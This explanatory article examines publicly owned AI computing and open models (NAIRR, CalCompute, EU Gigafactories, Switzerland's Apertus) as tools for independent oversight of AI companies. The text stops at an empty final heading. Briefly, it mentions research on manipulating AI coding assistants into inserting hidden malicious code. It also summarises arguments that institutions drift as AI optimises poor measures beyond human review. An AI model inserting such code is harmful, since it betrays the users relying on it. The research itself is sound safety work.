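# Publicly owned AI computing and models as a basis for independent oversight

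## What public AI infrastructure is and why overseers might need it

Public AI infrastructure is computing power, data or models that a government or public institution owns, funds or runs for public purposes. Examples include a national supercomputer for university researchers and a language model from a public laboratory. Governments have mostly built this infrastructure to help their scientists and industries. A narrower argument for it is that it could make oversight more independent. Regulators, courts, audit offices and independent researchers increasingly work with AI, and the most capable AI they can buy comes from the companies they oversee.

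The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, could easily end up in this position. PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI?* reports that the agency receives about 4,700 filings a day. An SEC web page (SEC, 2024, since updated) describes a task force created in August 2025 to bring AI into the agency's own work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed confidentially with the SEC in June 2026 to sell shares to the public, according to CBS News' *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO*. In October the SEC's enforcement chief told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026). An SEC analyst might then ask Claude to read Anthropic's filing and list the claims that need a closer look. This example is hypothetical,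 and the SEC's page does not name the agency's AI suppliers, but each step is plausible.

The analyst would have trouble telling whether the list was complete. It could fall short even if nobody at Anthropic had tampered with anything. If the model tends to overlook a certain kind of overstatement, and the company drafted its filing with help from the same model, both the company and the analyst could miss the weak passage. Anthropic would also set the price and decide when to retire the version that the SEC had learned to trust. Switching to a rival would be of limited help, because the SEC might then be reading one applicant's filing with another applicant's product. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had recently filed for its own share sale, and CBS News reported that analysts expected OpenAI to follow. Staff lawyers would presumably read every page of a filing this prominent themselves.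 The more serious worry is that after ten years of relying on the tool, few of the staff would remember how to do the work without it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes that worry much further. It argues that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on them for taxes, labour and officials who can refuse an order. As AI takes over the work, this dependence weakens, and institutions can drift away from what people want without any AI system rebelling. Each system may do exactly what its operators specified, but the specification may be a poor measure of success, such as cases closed when the purpose was to stop fraud. The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made a related point in *What failure looks like* (2019), where he argued that machine learning makes institutions better at getting "what we can measure". Kulveit and colleagues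 add that AI decisions may become too complex for people to review, and that any review may depend on still more AI. An institution in that state would be unable to notice that it was pursuing the wrong target.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that forecasts of this kind include only the feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding into catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas the history of technology is full of conflict and reversal. This criticism seems fair, but it does not weaken the case for independent tools, because opposition works better when somebody can see what is going wrong. Jedlička also stresses that people act on their interpretation of events, accurate or not, as when a false rumour of insolvency brings down a sound bank. Resistance to AI could therefore arise without good evidence and aim at the wrong target.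 Kulveit and colleagues do not list publicly owned AI among their remedies, but they admit that many institutions have no outside reference point against which to measure drift. A checking tool that does not come from the company under scrutiny would be a modest reference point of this kind.

### Layers of supply and senses of "public"

*The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) divides the supply of AI into four layers. The bottom layer is chips and the equipment that makes them. The second is data centres, including the servers and network cables, which train and run the models. The third is data, models and the online hubs that distribute them. The top layer is applications such as ChatGPT. A government can own one layer and buy everything beneath it. Switzerland's Apertus, for example, is a public project at the model layer, but that alone doesn't show who made the chips.

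"Public" covers just as wide a range of arrangements. A public body may own the resource, or it may pay for something that others own. The IndiaAI programme, for example, arranged access to more than 18,000 AI chips from ten companies, which keep the machines and rent them out at a discount for an initial three years. A company may publish its work under an open licence, as Meta did with PyTorch, a software library for building models. A non-profit may also build the resource, as the Allen Institute for AI did with its OLMo models, whose weights, training data and code anyone can inspect.

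The idea of public AI is older than the term. In November 2019, Ben Gansky, Michael Martin and Ganesh Sitaraman argued in *The New York Times* that AI was too important to leave to Google and Facebook, and called for government-run alternatives, from pools of data to finished models. The Public AI Network (2024), an advocacy group, credits the phrase "public AI" to Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who published "Build AI by the People, for the People" in *Foreign Policy* in June 2023. Several white papers from 2024 and 2025 define the term differently.

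The Public AI Network says public AI must have three features: access for everyone, free or at cost; ultimate control by the public; and funding that keeps it a public good permanently. A non-profit could in principle meet all three. Sitaraman and Parek count only what governments do, and exclude open-source projects without government backing because governments do not direct them. OLMo could therefore count as public AI under the Network's definition but not under theirs. Sitaraman and Parek also exclude regulation, while Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir, in *Policy 101*, include it if it treats private AI companies somewhat like utilities.

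*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, ranks projects on a "gradient of publicness" with six levels.

| Level | Kind of project | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Company shares components openly | Meta's PyTorch |
| 2 | Company runs a platform that also serves public goals | Hugging Face Hub, which hosts models and datasets |
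| 3 | Government pays for computing infrastructure | The EU's AI Factories |
| 4 | Public funds support datasets, benchmarks and tools | Mozilla's Common Voice |
| 5 | Fully open AI system that relies on commercial computing | OLMo |
| 6 | Public data, models and computing together | Spain's Alia |

The ranking is useful, but a higher level is not always better for an oversight body. An auditor who fears that a cloud company will end a contract gains more from a public data centre at level 3, where they could run any model they can download, than from OLMo at level 5. A researcher who wants to know what went into a model's training would choose OLMo. Even level 6, which Sieker and colleagues call fully autonomous, covers data, models and computing infrastructure but not where the chips came from.

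*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a taxonomy of collectively run AI, distinguishes providing public computing from letting its users govern it. By this distinction, the large American and European programmes provide computing at scale but are still some way from user governance. An audit office, for example, might receive time on a public supercomputer but have no say in whether it gets any the next year.

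### Four ways governments build it

Sitaraman and Parek compared national and state programmes and found four approaches, several of which often coexist in one country.

Under outsourced provision, the government arranges for private firms to supply the resource. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) works this way, offering researchers computing and models donated mostly by companies. Under networked collaboration, the state pays, and universities, research institutes and non-profits run the resource. In New York's Empire AI, for example, the state provides money and scientists at partner universities guide the technical decisions. China is an example of what Sitaraman and Parek call state-corporate fusion. Its government supplies venture capital to AI start-ups, holds stakes in emerging firms and has considerable influence over the large ones. A public option is a resource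 that the government creates and runs itself, alongside private competitors, such as Japan's AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI), which both public researchers and companies can use.

These approaches differ greatly in how well they support oversight. Outsourcing is the fastest, and an SEC that bought access to Claude would be doing this. Sitaraman and Parek argue that it leaves officials with less knowledge of the technology and more dependence on a few suppliers, which makes those suppliers harder to regulate. Their reasoning is plausible, but they support it with argument and examples and do not measure the effect. Fusion gives a government more influence over developers, but it also ties the government's interests to theirs. In the United Arab Emirates, where members of the royal families both invest in AI projects and head government agencies, the scale of state involvement is often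 unclear.

Networks and public options do more to build a public staff who understand the systems, and Sitaraman and Parek expect some of that expertise to reach regulators. Both need many years of funding, and ABCI is small compared with private infrastructure. Governments usually make these choices to promote economic growth, research, competition and national security. Better oversight appears in the literature mainly as a welcome side effect, so an auditor who applies for time on one of these machines may get no priority over other applicants.

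### What overseers would use it for

Oversight bodies can use AI to do their own work, to test a developer's model, or to study how models behave. Their own work includes searching filings, translating evidence and drafting reports. For these tasks, an audit office needs a competent model and a confidential place to run it, but it often doesn't need the best model available.

An evaluator testing a company's model might send it thousands of dangerous requests and have a second model grade the answers. The grading model and the computer it runs on can be public, but the evaluator still needs access to the model being tested. If that model is closed, outsiders can reach it only through the developer's service, so the developer controls their access.

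Research into how models behave requires the most resources. To find the source of an unwanted behavior, a researcher may want to retrain a model without part of its data and see whether the behavior disappears. That takes the training data, the training code, and a great deal of computing power.

An overseer can be independent in three ways, which advocates of public AI do not always distinguish. Independence of supply means that no outside company or foreign government can cut off the tool, alter it or make it unaffordable. Independence of error means that the checking model does not tend to fail on the same cases as the model it checks. Independence from government means that the government of the day cannot control the infrastructure or cut its funding to protect itself from scrutiny. Schneier and colleagues write that public AI would help ensure "government independence from market actors",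 which is close to independence of supply, but a court or an audit office also needs independence from the government.

Falcon, a publicly owned language model from the United Arab Emirates intended for Arabic speakers, shows how public ownership can make auditors independent of foreign companies but not of their own government. Emirati auditors could run Falcon on state machines, and no American developer could withdraw it or change it overnight. This would give them independence of supply at the model layer. But if they used Falcon to investigate a ministry, the people under investigation might have influence over the model's budget and its next round of training. Public ownership would also not settle whether Falcon makes the same mistakes as American models, since that depends on how its developers trained it.

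### Who owns the computing power

Public institutions once owned most of the world's large AI machines. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public data on about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, counting only those with at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine of their time. Governments and universities owned about 60% of the total performance in 2019 and about 15% in 2025, while the companies' share rose from less than 40% to about 80%. The rest was under mixed public and private ownership. Much of the change is due to the cost of the largest systems. The hardware for xAI's Colossus, the largest supercomputer in the data, cost an estimated $7 billion, while the most expensive government systems, Frontier and El Capitan in the United States, cost about $600 million each.

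The dataset covers only 10–20% of existing capacity, so the percentages are rough. The true public share is probably below 15%, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do.

Public computing power has grown quickly even as its share of the total has fallen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, found that the total computing power of public systems grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, compared with 2.7 for private ones. Over six years, those rates multiply public capacity by about 34 and private capacity by nearly 390. For an agency's own work, the 34-fold growth matters more, because searching a given set of filings takes no more computing when xAI builds a bigger data centre. But the computing needed to retrain a model close to the best available rises with the industry's spending, so public institutions have fallen further behind on that task every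 year.

The closest newer figures come from the data behind Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which groups chips by owner but does not separate out a public share. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The remaining 29% includes smaller cloud companies, Chinese buyers and AI developers, so it is not a measure of public ownership. National AI programmes do not necessarily change who owns the chips. Epoch AI notes that "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support in their national interest, made up around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them.

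Anyone with enough money can rent computing power, so ownership is an imperfect guide to access. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. Money is usually the obstacle for independent researchers. Pilz and colleagues note that renting more than a few thousand chips, even briefly, can be too expensive for academics, who then use smaller models instead. Most academics work far below that scale. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. In 2024, industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models, and Epoch AI found none that originated in academia.

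Pilz and colleagues expect this shift to harm oversight. Academics, who have traditionally provided independent evaluation, will have less access to the most powerful systems, and governments will find it harder to follow what companies are building. One option they suggest for governments is to require companies to report the performance of their largest supercomputers and the total extent of their infrastructure. This option needs no publicly owned computers.

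## The case for public computing power

Even a mandatory report comes from the company it describes, so someone else has to be able to check it. Supporters of public computing power argue that outsiders cannot test what AI companies claim about their systems without machines of their own, which now cost more than universities, charities and most public agencies can afford. They conclude that the state should supply the computing power and leave the research to others.

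*The Case for Public AI Infrastructure*, an early 2024 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that public research has to "at least keep pace" with the leading AI companies. The writer mainly worries that a company could find new ways to control its models, or to use them against the public, without anyone outside knowing. At the time, Stanford University had several hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, while Meta expected to have 350,000 by the end of the year. The leading companies had already tried most of the ideas academics were working on, often at a larger scale, and were publishing less of what they learned.

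The writer is also sceptical of most AI regulation, and thinks government should spend less effort telling developers what to do and more building things. This helps explain why public computing can win support from people who oppose stricter laws, but it also means some supporters have no particular reason to design it for regulators.

Nagar and Eaves (2025) also argue in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* that universities and charities cannot bid against companies for chips without outside support. These institutions earn little from producing public goods, such as scientific findings, which everyone can use and nobody can easily charge for. A published audit of an AI model is also a public good, because every customer of the model benefits from it without having to pay.

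The argument is strongest for research into how models behave, which may require retraining a model many times. It is weaker for testing closed models, because extra chips do not give researchers more access to them.

### The National AI Research Resource

The best-known attempt to act on the argument is the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), led by the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds university research. A federal task force, called for by a 2020 law, began planning NAIRR in 2021. In 2023 it estimated the full cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Hyperdimensional considered this modest compared with many other federal programmes, but noted that Congress would have to commit the money.

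NSF began the National AI Research Resource with a pilot in January 2024. Antypas, who ran NSF's office for research computing, explained in *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through the National AI Research Resource* (2024) that it was needed because many people who could contribute to AI research lacked the necessary resources, which were costly and hard to navigate.

Oversight was nearly the purpose of the first call for proposals, which was mainly for work on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Testing and evaluation came first among the research goals that Dillon (2024) reported. The emphasis had shifted by January 2026, when the first focus area combined AI methods for scientific discovery with better "interpretability, security and trust", and the others included faster innovation and a larger AI workforce. Researchers who test models still qualify, but they compete with many more people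 who want to use AI for chemistry or medicine.

The pilot had served just over 400 research teams and educators after 18 months and about 900 after two and a half years, according to Bruch (2026) in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*. It was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, but on 1 September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn it into a lasting programme. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, and NSF will pay $35 million over five years.

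The centre will use that money for coordination, which includes running a single web portal, helping users, and dealing with the many organisations that supply resources. The terms in NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) provide no money for it to buy or operate the machines that researchers use, do its own research, or hold competitions for new resources. Its funding depends on NAIRR's priorities, its own performance and the money available, and NSF will review it after two years.

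The terms do give users some voice by requiring the centre to set up a forum of NAIRR users, who will elect a chair and a board. This is a small step towards letting users govern the computing they use, though company partners have their own forum for giving feedback to NSF and the centre.

### How much money the programme has

NSF's budget documents make it hard to tell how close NAIRR has come to the task force's plan. The AI chapter of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) gives one total for all the agency's AI work, including research grants and education. That total was $965 million in the 2025 plan. The 2026 figure is listed as "TBD", so the agency had not settled it when it published the request in April. For 2027, NSF asked for $655 million, about a third less than in 2025. The request would cut the whole agency's budget by 54%, according to the Association of American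 Universities. NSF also promises to move NAIRR beyond the pilot stage, but the chapter doesn't include an amount for doing so.

NSF (2026) put 2025 awards from the office that houses NAIRR's management at $249 million, spread over about 380 award actions. That is less than 60% of what the task force wanted for NAIRR alone in an average year, and the office also pays for many other things. The Council of Graduate Schools' *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025) lists $25 million for the pilot in a House committee's proposal for 2026, which was not final law. That is about 6% of the task force's planned yearly average.

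Other budgets help to fill the gap. NSF uses its construction account to fund the Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a large academic computing project led from Texas, and requested $81 million for it for 2027. The director of the Texas centre told Bruch that the facility will provide the computing NAIRR users need for large-scale work. In August 2026 NSF also announced a $100 million programme for state and regional AI hubs. These figures suggest that NAIRR has run on a fraction of its planned budget and has relied on machines bought for wider purposes and gifts from companies.

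### How a researcher gets computing time

Suppose a university team wants to know which part of a model's training data leads it to flatter its users. The team plans to retrain a small open model 20 times, leaving out a different part of the data each time. A trial run used eight GPUs for 50 hours, so the full study needs 20 × 8 × 50 = 8,000 GPU-hours. On the four GPUs that a typical academic can use at once, this would take about 12 weeks of uninterrupted running.

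Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe what the team would have to do. Its members must work through an eligible organisation in the United States. They must use the computing time within 12 months and make their results openly available. The application then goes through these steps:

1. The team submits a proposal of up to three pages at any time of year. It sets out the scientific goal, the calculation behind the 8,000 hours, the technical help needed and the team's experience.
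2. At least two reviewers assess the proposal, in rounds that take place about once a month. They consider its fit with the focus areas, its feasibility, the team's readiness and experience, and whether the team really needs NAIRR's resources.
3. A matching committee assigns successful proposals to machines. It may offer fewer hours than the team requested, or a different machine.
4. The team hears the result within three months of applying.
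5. The operator of the machine sets up the team's accounts, which takes one to three weeks.
6. The team starts work and reports on its progress.

A team without test results can first ask for a start-up allocation, which gives it one resource for up to three months. Reviewers decide on these requests within two weeks.

This procedure is light by the standards of research funding, but it is slow for a regulator who wants to examine a model released last week, since a full allocation could take almost four months. The start-up route is fast enough, but it is meant for preparing larger projects. No review criterion gives extra weight to an applicant with a legal duty to check companies.

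The third step creates a more serious difficulty because every supplier, including AI companies, has a representative on the matching committee. According to a copy of the call published by Granted AI, these representatives can see the reviews of proposals for their resources. A team that requested OpenAI's free credits to examine an OpenAI model could therefore reveal its plans to OpenAI before it began. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from the companies, but only if all the resources they request are government-funded. NAIRR also publishes each lead researcher's name with information about the allocation, which academics usually accept but an agency preparing an investigation could not.

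### Who supplies the machines

Many organisations own the machines that NAIRR offers. Dahan and colleagues list five federally supported systems at university computing centres, all with chips from Nvidia's H100 generation.

| System | Where it runs | H100-generation chips |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | Texas Advanced Computing Center | 608 |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications | 456 |
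| Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 |
| Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 |

Together they have 1,360 of these chips. The federal list also includes more than 800 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, several experimental processors, and a secure system for statistical work on confidential federal data. Some of these resources also serve other NSF programmes, so not all of their computing hours go to NAIRR users.

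Companies and non-profits contribute the rest in kind, through cloud computing, software, access to models and expert help. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* counts 28 such contributors but gives no total value for their gifts. NSF announced that Voltage Park, a cloud company, had promised one million H100 GPU-hours. The five public systems above would produce that many in about a month of continuous running. The gift is generous by academic standards and enough for 125 studies like the one on flattery, but the hours will eventually run out.

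Donated resources can also disappear at short notice. In January 2026, contributions from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Nvidia's cloud service were paused, leaving those from IBM, Microsoft and Voltage Park. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program* warns that resources may leave the pilot once projects have claimed the hours on offer, so the supply can shrink even if every company keeps its promises. A regulator that built its testing around donated computing would depend heavily on the donors.

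The same problem affects access to models. Anthropic and OpenAI both contribute services to NAIRR, which lets researchers without much money study closed models. This is useful for many projects, but the researchers rely on services supplied by the company they are studying.

Nagar and Eaves estimated in August 2025 that NAIRR offered about 3.77 exaFLOPS (3.77 × 10¹⁸ calculations per second), equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100 chips. Meta aimed to have 70 times as many by the end of 2024. Nagar and Eaves consider NAIRR's capacity too small for US universities, let alone other public bodies.

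Whether NAIRR has too little computing power for oversight depends on the task. California's law defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. A single run of that size would occupy all of NAIRR's capacity for about 307 days at its full theoretical speed, or just over two years at a more realistic 40% of that speed, and 900 teams would have to stop work in the meantime. NAIRR therefore cannot help anyone rebuild a frontier model to check how it came to behave as it does. But it can easily support retraining small models or running open-weight ones. The shortage that Nagar and Eaves describe is real for science as a whole but much less severe for these kinds of checking.

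### Projects that test AI models

Some teams have used NAIRR to test AI models, though published examples are few. Researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette developed MalInstructCoder to find out whether someone could manipulate AI coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code while their work looked normal. They concluded that attacks on the assistants were a new security risk. NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* describes how doctoral students at the University of Utah used DeltaAI to test the accuracy and reliability of compressed language models, which are cheaper to run than the originals. A small public agency might well choose a compressed model, so it would want to know what the compression had damaged.

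A team at Cornell University built KnotGym, a simulated environment in which models look at images of ropes and try to tie or untie them. The models handled simple untying well but did worse as the knots became more complex. Northeastern University's National Deep Inference Fabric will also use NAIRR resources, for a shared service that lets researchers across the country examine the internal computations of large language models without each team needing its own expensive machine. Of the four projects, this one comes closest to permanent infrastructure for independent checking.

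An overseer could use the knowledge these projects produce, but NSF's descriptions do not show any of the teams checking a named company's claims about its product. The other projects on NSF's anniversary page are about identifying farm pests and planning treatment for cervical cancer. NSF chose these examples to advertise the programme, and the hundreds of projects it did not feature may well include audits. But if auditing AI companies were a central purpose of NAIRR, NSF would probably have featured an audit.

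### California puts regulation and computing in one law

California has combined rules for AI developers with a plan for public computing. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), companies that train frontier models must publish a report on each new one and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and regularly send the office summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally.

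The same law provides for CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The California Legislature describes it as "a fully owned and hosted cloud platform", with staff to run it and train its users. It would be part of the University of California if possible. An analysis for the California State Assembly described its purpose as supporting AI research and safety testing. The combination looks promising because an office that receives a company's risk assessment could ask university researchers to repeat some of the tests on a machine that the company does not control.

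CalCompute has not yet been set up. The law creates a consortium to design it and requires a report by 1 January 2027, but these provisions take effect only when the Legislature funds them. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, says that the Legislature had provided no money by May 2026 and that the 14-member consortium cannot form without it. In August, California's register of reports (*Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*) still showed no report from the consortium. A group of volunteers has asked for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, so that it can write the report itself.

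The consortium is supposed to propose the rules for using CalCompute, so no oversight body, including the Office of Emergency Services, has a right to use it yet. Researchers and start-ups have been the expected users since the bill's early stages. If the consortium does meet, that would be the easiest moment to reserve a share of computing time for the office or for researchers working on its behalf.

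The duties on developers have no such condition, so California can collect the companies' own accounts of risk but has no public computing cluster to check them with. In July 2026 StateScoop reported that the state had negotiated half-price access to Anthropic's Claude for its agencies. CalCompute would not have replaced this contract, because a cluster for safety research and a language model for office work meet different needs. But the state has moved faster to buy from one of the companies it regulates than to fund a way to check them.

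An essay in Hyperdimensional foresaw part of the problem in an earlier version of the plan. It points to California's budget deficit, then $68 billion, and the state's lack of experience in running machines of this kind. It also argues that a single federal programme would be better because states would compete with each other for scarce chips. The warning about money has proved right so far, but a federal programme is not obviously safer because its own yearly funding is uncertain.

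### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Research Resource is closer to direct state provision. In *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Davies and Vipra (2025) place it among schemes that governments design specifically for AI, which they consider effective for supporting AI research, including safety research. They also found that most public computing schemes primarily serve researchers rather than wider uses in the public interest. A guaranteed number of computing hours would be more useful to Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, than a general aim of supporting safety research. It could then respond to a new model without waiting in a queue, although it would still depend on the government for both its funding and the machines.

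The European Union gives public bodies a clearer route. EuroHPC, its joint supercomputing programme, had a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Academics, research institutes, public-sector bodies and companies can all apply for time on its machines. Nagar and Eaves report that access is free but companies must publish the results of their work. A national audit office could therefore apply in its own name, but it would have to be approved on the same terms as other applicants and would not be guaranteed access.

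The EU has since built AI Factories around this network. These are centres that combine supercomputers with support for AI developers in fields such as health and manufacturing. The EU planned to have 15 of them by 2026, with nine new supercomputers that would triple EuroHPC's capacity for AI. An auditor might benefit from the extra capacity, but would also face more competition for it from the start-ups and other companies that are central to the programme.

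### Buying time in AI Gigafactories

AI Gigafactories are the EU's next and much larger step. The European Commission opened a call for seven of them in July 2026 and aims to have them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). The Commission expects each to need at least €4–5 billion of investment. Private groups will finance, build and run them.

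Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that EU law allowed the public sector either to help pay for the equipment or to promise to buy computing time, and that the Commission chose the second option. The EU's purchases are capped at 17% of the cost of a facility's computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match them.

For a Gigafactory with €3 billion of computing equipment, the EU can commit to buying at most €510 million of computing time. If it commits the full amount, the states must commit at least as much, which brings the public total to €1.02 billion or more. That minimum is 34% of the cost of the equipment, or about 23% of the total investment if the whole facility costs €4.5 billion. The private partners must still raise the money to build it, because the EU and the states pay only for time on a working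 machine.

The EU has committed €1 billion for the first phase, not quite enough to fund two such facilities at the 17% limit of €510 million each. If the money were split evenly among seven, each would get about €143 million, or less than 5% of the equipment cost in this example. A further €4 billion is planned for later expansion, but it depends on the next long-term EU budget. The full €5 billion would cover the €3.57 billion needed to reach the 17% limit at all seven. Until that budget passes, the public share could be much smaller than 17%.

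In the tender, the public authorities are a "strategic anchor customer", which means they promise in advance to buy a large amount of computing time. This makes it easier for the operator to raise money from others. In return, the authorities receive a guaranteed share of the computing time and can decide who uses it, which could include a regulator. But they do not necessarily own any part of the machine. The operator runs the facility and sells the remaining time, and when the purchase contract ends, the authorities need a new one to keep their share.

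Some of the other customers may be companies that the public side wants to depend on less. The tender lets global cloud companies act as anchor customers, especially in the early years. They may keep control over the capacity they use, and the services they provide from it may be exempt from the sovereignty conditions for the rest of the facility. Bidders that rely on a few large customers must explain how they will find a wider range of European customers over time. Open Future sees a contradiction here, because the companies with enough demand to make a Gigafactory profitable are probably the ones that already dominate European cloud computing.

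These terms have a reasonable defence. If European demand is too small to support a facility of this size, the alternatives are a smaller facility or a much larger bill for taxpayers. It also matters little to an auditor who needs a few thousand GPU-hours who rents the other racks, as long as the operator honours the contract and protects confidential data. The objection is stronger from the taxpayer's side. Davies and Vipra warn that when governments pay for access to commercial computing, they may subsidise established companies without reducing dependence on suppliers. Unlike an ordinary voucher scheme, the Gigafactory purchases help create new capacity, but the warning applies to any public money that ends up supporting a facility mainly for large cloud companies.

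The terms that Open Future describes do not reserve any of the public computing time for oversight, but the EU and the states could still do so when they divide up the hours they buy. One per cent of €1.02 billion is €10.2 million, which would buy 3.4 million GPU-hours at an assumed price of €3 each, enough for 425 studies of the size described earlier. The authorities would need to fix the share in advance and let the overseers choose their own projects, because an audit office that had to ask a ministry for time for each project would also have to tell the ministry what it wanted to investigate.

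## The case for fully open public models

An audit office that gets time on a public computer still has to choose a model to run there. Most of the strong models it could download come from companies such as Meta, Alibaba and Google, which publish the weights but not the training data. Supporters of fully open public models think a body that checks others should be able to check its own model, including which texts it learned from, what its developers filtered out and whose values they trained it to follow. The body can do this only if the weights, training data, code and training method are all public.

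In *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) compare open weights with ordinary open-source software. Anyone with a program's source code can read how it works, change it and rebuild it to check its makers' claims. Weights are a finished product, billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. An outsider with only the weights can run the model and study its answers, but cannot verify the developer's account of how it made the model safe. Many of the decisions that matter for safety also come earlier, when developers choose and clean the training data.

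Researchers can use open weights to examine a model's internal computations, which is the purpose of the National Deep Inference Fabric, and to adapt the model to new tasks. But neither activity reveals what the developer put into the model.

Companies can also stop publishing weights. Tan and colleagues cite a report that Llama 4 will be the last of Meta's open-weight Llama models. An audit office could keep using a copy it had already downloaded, but after a few years the model would be outdated and have no successor.

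Few developers publish everything. In a May 2026 talk, Schlag (2026), who co-leads the Swiss project Apertus, listed six prominent ones, most of them public or non-profit institutions. They include the Allen Institute for AI with OLMo, a university in Abu Dhabi with K2, and AI Singapore with SEA-LION. In the white paper on public AI for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, Sieker and colleagues recommend that governments strengthen this group. They want one state-of-the-art "capstone model" alongside smaller specialised ones, supported by public computing power and trained staff. They aim to create a lasting ability to build open models, which they do not think should depend on beating the commercial laboratories.

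Critics object that governments run technology projects badly. Tan and colleagues accept the concern but point to the internet, GPS and the Hubble Space Telescope. These examples show that public bodies can build difficult things, but not that they can replace them as often as language models require. Other critics would rather regulate private developers than pay for new models. Tan and colleagues reply that rules can restrain harmful conduct but don't give anyone a usable tool. This is a good answer for an audit office that needs its own model, although a law could also make a company open its training data to inspectors.

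### How Switzerland trained Apertus

Apertus, named after the Latin for "open", is the clearest example of the fully open public model that supporters want. ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal technology universities, released it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to EPFL's launch announcement, *Apertus*, CSCS provided more than 10 million GPU-hours for the model and related research. The ETH Board, which supervises the federal universities, also funded the work, and the telecoms company Swisscom contributed.

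*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the model's technical report, describes two versions, one with 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights) and one with 70 billion. The team trained both on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the text is not in English. Training started with broad web text and moved in stages towards more selective sources with more mathematics and computer code. The team saved copies of the model along the way.

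The training took place on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia chips. The larger model used up to 4,096 of them at once, and its main run took about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures and downtime. That is as much as 750 studies of flattery like the one described earlier. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that a repeat, including such overheads, would take about 90 days on 4,096 chips, or roughly 8.8 million GPU-hours. The main run needed 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, about a fifteenth of the threshold at which California's law counts a model as frontier. A small, rich country can therefore train a model of this size on a machine it already owns.

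The team published the weights, copies of the model saved during training, the training code, and the scripts that rebuild the training data. It also published its mistakes, which an auditor would want to know about when deciding how far to trust a tool. Late in the run, the engineers switched to a less precise number format that made training about 26% faster, but they switched back after some 300 billion tokens because the model's errors had risen sharply. They also suspect that they adjusted the larger model's weights too cautiously throughout, and say that a tight schedule kept them from testing this.

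### Website opt-outs and personal data

Many websites use a file called robots.txt to tell automated visitors what they may copy. Developers who respect these files usually check them only when they copy a page. If a newspaper first blocked AI companies in 2024, a typical dataset would still contain the newspaper's earlier articles.

The Apertus team applied websites' refusals of AI crawling retroactively. It retrieved the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language web domains that supplied the most text and the million largest in other languages. If a file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked material from the whole collection, which goes back to 2013, so a newspaper that blocked them would have its old articles removed too. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others. The team kept text from any site whose file it could not retrieve,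 so the data may still include pages from smaller or defunct sites whose owners had objected.

To mask personal data, the team used pattern-matching software that replaced email addresses, IP addresses and IBAN bank account numbers with neutral markers, except in mathematical and programming data, where it raised too many false alarms. The patterns do not cover names or home addresses, so someone named in a local newspaper's report on a trial may well still appear in the data. This matters if a court is going to use the model.

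The team also trained classifiers to find toxic text in nine languages and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each. It left the smaller languages unfiltered because they had too little text to spare.

Compliance made the model somewhat weaker. In a trial with the smaller version, Hernández-Cano and colleagues removed conversation examples whose licences did not clearly allow reuse. Average scores fell by about 6%, and the score on one strict test of general knowledge halved. The team accepted the lower scores so that others could lawfully build on the model. A public body should probably make the same choice, since it could hardly enforce the law with a tool built on material that its makers had no right to use.

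### Limiting what the model can recite

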